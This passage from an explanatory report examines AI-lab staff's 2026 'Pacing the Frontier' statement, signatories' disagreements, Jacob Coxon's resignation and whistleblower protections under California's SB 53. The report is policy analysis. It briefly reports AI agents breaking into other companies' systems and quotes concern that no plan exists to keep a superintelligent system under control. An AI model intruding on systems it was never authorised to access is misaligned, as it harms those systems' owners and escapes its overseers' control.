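| Others | Not in Tech.co's breakdown | 18 | 2% |

At OpenAI, 22 times as many people signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 as signed in support of SB 1047 in 2024. Some of them may have become more worried as models improved and AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems. But the 2026 statement also asked for much less. SB 1047 contained specific duties and fines, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* asks for the means to slow development later and proposes no rule that would change anyone's work now.

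Signing was also safer for staff in 2026 because their employers were more supportive. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also helped organise it. Google was more guarded, and Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, quote only a general statement from the company that it was committed to developing AI safely.

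The statement's wording made it easy for people with different views to sign. A supporter, thezvi, praised it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* for asking only for preparation, avoiding words such as "pause" and "shutdown", and not spelling out the worst dangers. These choices probably attracted more signatures, but they make it harder to tell what the signatories would accept. The survey on AI systems with feelings had the same problem because its safeguards were unspecified.

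### What the signatories disagreed about

By the end of the first day, 70 signatories had added personal comments, some of which conflict. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wrote that the risks were too serious for voluntary commitments alone and called for "binding regulatory oversight" now. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, even before the government became involved.

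Several signatories were wary of government. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new tools would not be "expansive or excessive". His colleague Joseph Krisciunas called his endorsement conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture and distrusted what any government might do with such powerful technology. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing AI could do more harm than good if governments did it carelessly, but preferred a planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis.

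These reservations are mostly about who would control the tools and how well they would work. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, for example, feared that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power in a few hands. Someone with these views might support one safety law and oppose another, so a legislator can't assume that all 1,134 signatories support a particular bill.

Many comments describe the same trap as the race model of Han and colleagues. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would help but that no actor was willing to stop alone. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic made a similar point: "We can't do this unless everyone does." These employees seem to find a limit acceptable if it also binds their competitors, and perhaps useful only then.

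The statement could lead to limits on the signatories' own work, but it is a poor test of reactance because they proposed the idea themselves. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the early stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down deliberately. He might feel differently if an official ordered his team to stop next month.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, also signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He resigned six weeks later, on 8 September. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a thread of seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that the thread had 169 million views.

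Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks. He said people at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that he considered Anthropic's efforts sincere but thought no company could safely build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

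Senior colleagues largely agreed with Coxon. The Straits Times reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called him "correct" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system under control (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

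Yet Hubinger and Amodei stayed. People with similar views of the danger can evidently act very differently, depending on whether they think their company makes things better or worse. This makes resignations hard to interpret. Even if nobody else at Anthropic resigned that week, that wouldn't mean everyone else was content.

Coxon resigned because he thought the companies faced too few limits. He said that preventing a global race might require costly steps, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and he urged other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions. His departure added to the pressure for regulation. The Straits Times reports that it drew a broader reaction from American lawmakers, including several Republicans, than earlier staff warnings had.

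Coxon is only one person, but giving up a job at Anthropic is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a statement, so there is little reason to doubt that he meant what he wrote.

### Why letters can't show what most staff think

The 2026 signatories included 191 people at Google and 62 at Meta. Each company employs tens of thousands of people, so the signatories were well under 1% of staff, although most of those employees have nothing to do with frontier models. The share was certainly higher at Anthropic, which had 533 signatories, and OpenAI, which had 330. If each had 2,500 employees, the signatories would be 21% of Anthropic's staff and 13% of OpenAI's. If each had 5,000, the shares would be 11% and 7%.

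Staff who didn't sign may have disagreed, had no opinion, missed the statement, or agreed but avoided petitions on principle. If 11% of a company signed, the share that supported the request could in theory be from about 11% to nearly 100%. People who feel strongly are the most likely to sign, so the signatories' comments probably express more alarm than a typical employee's would.

Fear of reprisal could keep some staff from signing public statements. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had required departing employees to give up the right to criticise it or lose vested shares worth millions of dollars. They also said it had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. Even in 2026, when their employers mostly approved of the statement, 24% of the signatories withheld their names, though some of them may simply have disliked publicity.

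Approval from company leaders could instead increase the number of signatures. Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so a junior employee there might have signed to fit in, or because they worried that a missing name would look bad. This may help explain why almost half of the signatures came from Anthropic. The 15 OpenAI employees who backed SB 1047 had no such encouragement, so each of their signatures is better evidence of personal conviction than a 2026 signature on *Pacing the Frontier*.

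An anonymous survey of all staff would be more informative, particularly if it asked about a specific rule, such as the outside reviews that the Massachusetts Senate proposed.

### Pacing the industry and rules at work

None of these letters concerns the security checks or training pauses that a company may impose on its own engineers. An engineer could sign *Pacing the Frontier* in July and be furious in August when her manager restricts what her AI agents can access. Or she might welcome the restriction because it gives her time to fix something that worries her.

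Three Anthropic employees have complained that safety gets too little time. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint" every few months to prevent new risks. Grace Atwood said that safety gets brief, well-intentioned attention before everybody returns to the race, and Jeremy Hadfield had seen the pace put pressure on companies to cut corners. Their complaint is similar to that of the office workers who broke security policies because the policies got in the way of their jobs.

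If time is the main problem, a compulsory pause could be popular with safety teams and unpopular with product teams waiting to launch. A company could learn more from its own records than from a petition. It could check how often engineers asked for exemptions or bypassed a control during a pause, and whether they went back to their old habits afterwards. Frequent requests wouldn't necessarily indicate resentment, since a badly designed control can block harmless work.

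### Whistleblower protection in SB 53

Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that if a developer does something seriously unsafe, its employees will be the first to know. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and over a dozen other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google called for better protection for AI whistleblowers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). A California law in force since 2022 already let workers talk about discrimination and harassment even if they had signed a non-disclosure agreement, but it didn't cover warnings about dangerous models.

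California's SB 1047 would have protected employees who told the state's attorney general that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Markup found that the companies fighting the bill said almost nothing about this protection. They evidently objected more strongly to other clauses, though their silence doesn't show that they supported this one.

The idea returned in SB 53. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a draft says the bill would protect employees who report to the authorities or to management when they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a "critical risk", or that the developer has misrepresented how it manages such risks. Developers would also have to tell staff about these rights and set up a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. Protecting reports of danger is important because many risky decisions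 about AI break no law, so an employee would have no offence to report.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the law reduced the number of people eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final law gives its new protections only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes contractors, and probably most of the engineers who train models or build products.

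Coxon, for example, worked on pretraining, so he might well not have qualified. The law also covers reports to the authorities or within the company, not posts on X. Excluding engineers could matter for safety, because the person who first notices a model behaving strangely during training may not have a safety job. She can tell a colleague who is covered, but that colleague would then have to decide whether to act on something she hadn't seen herself.
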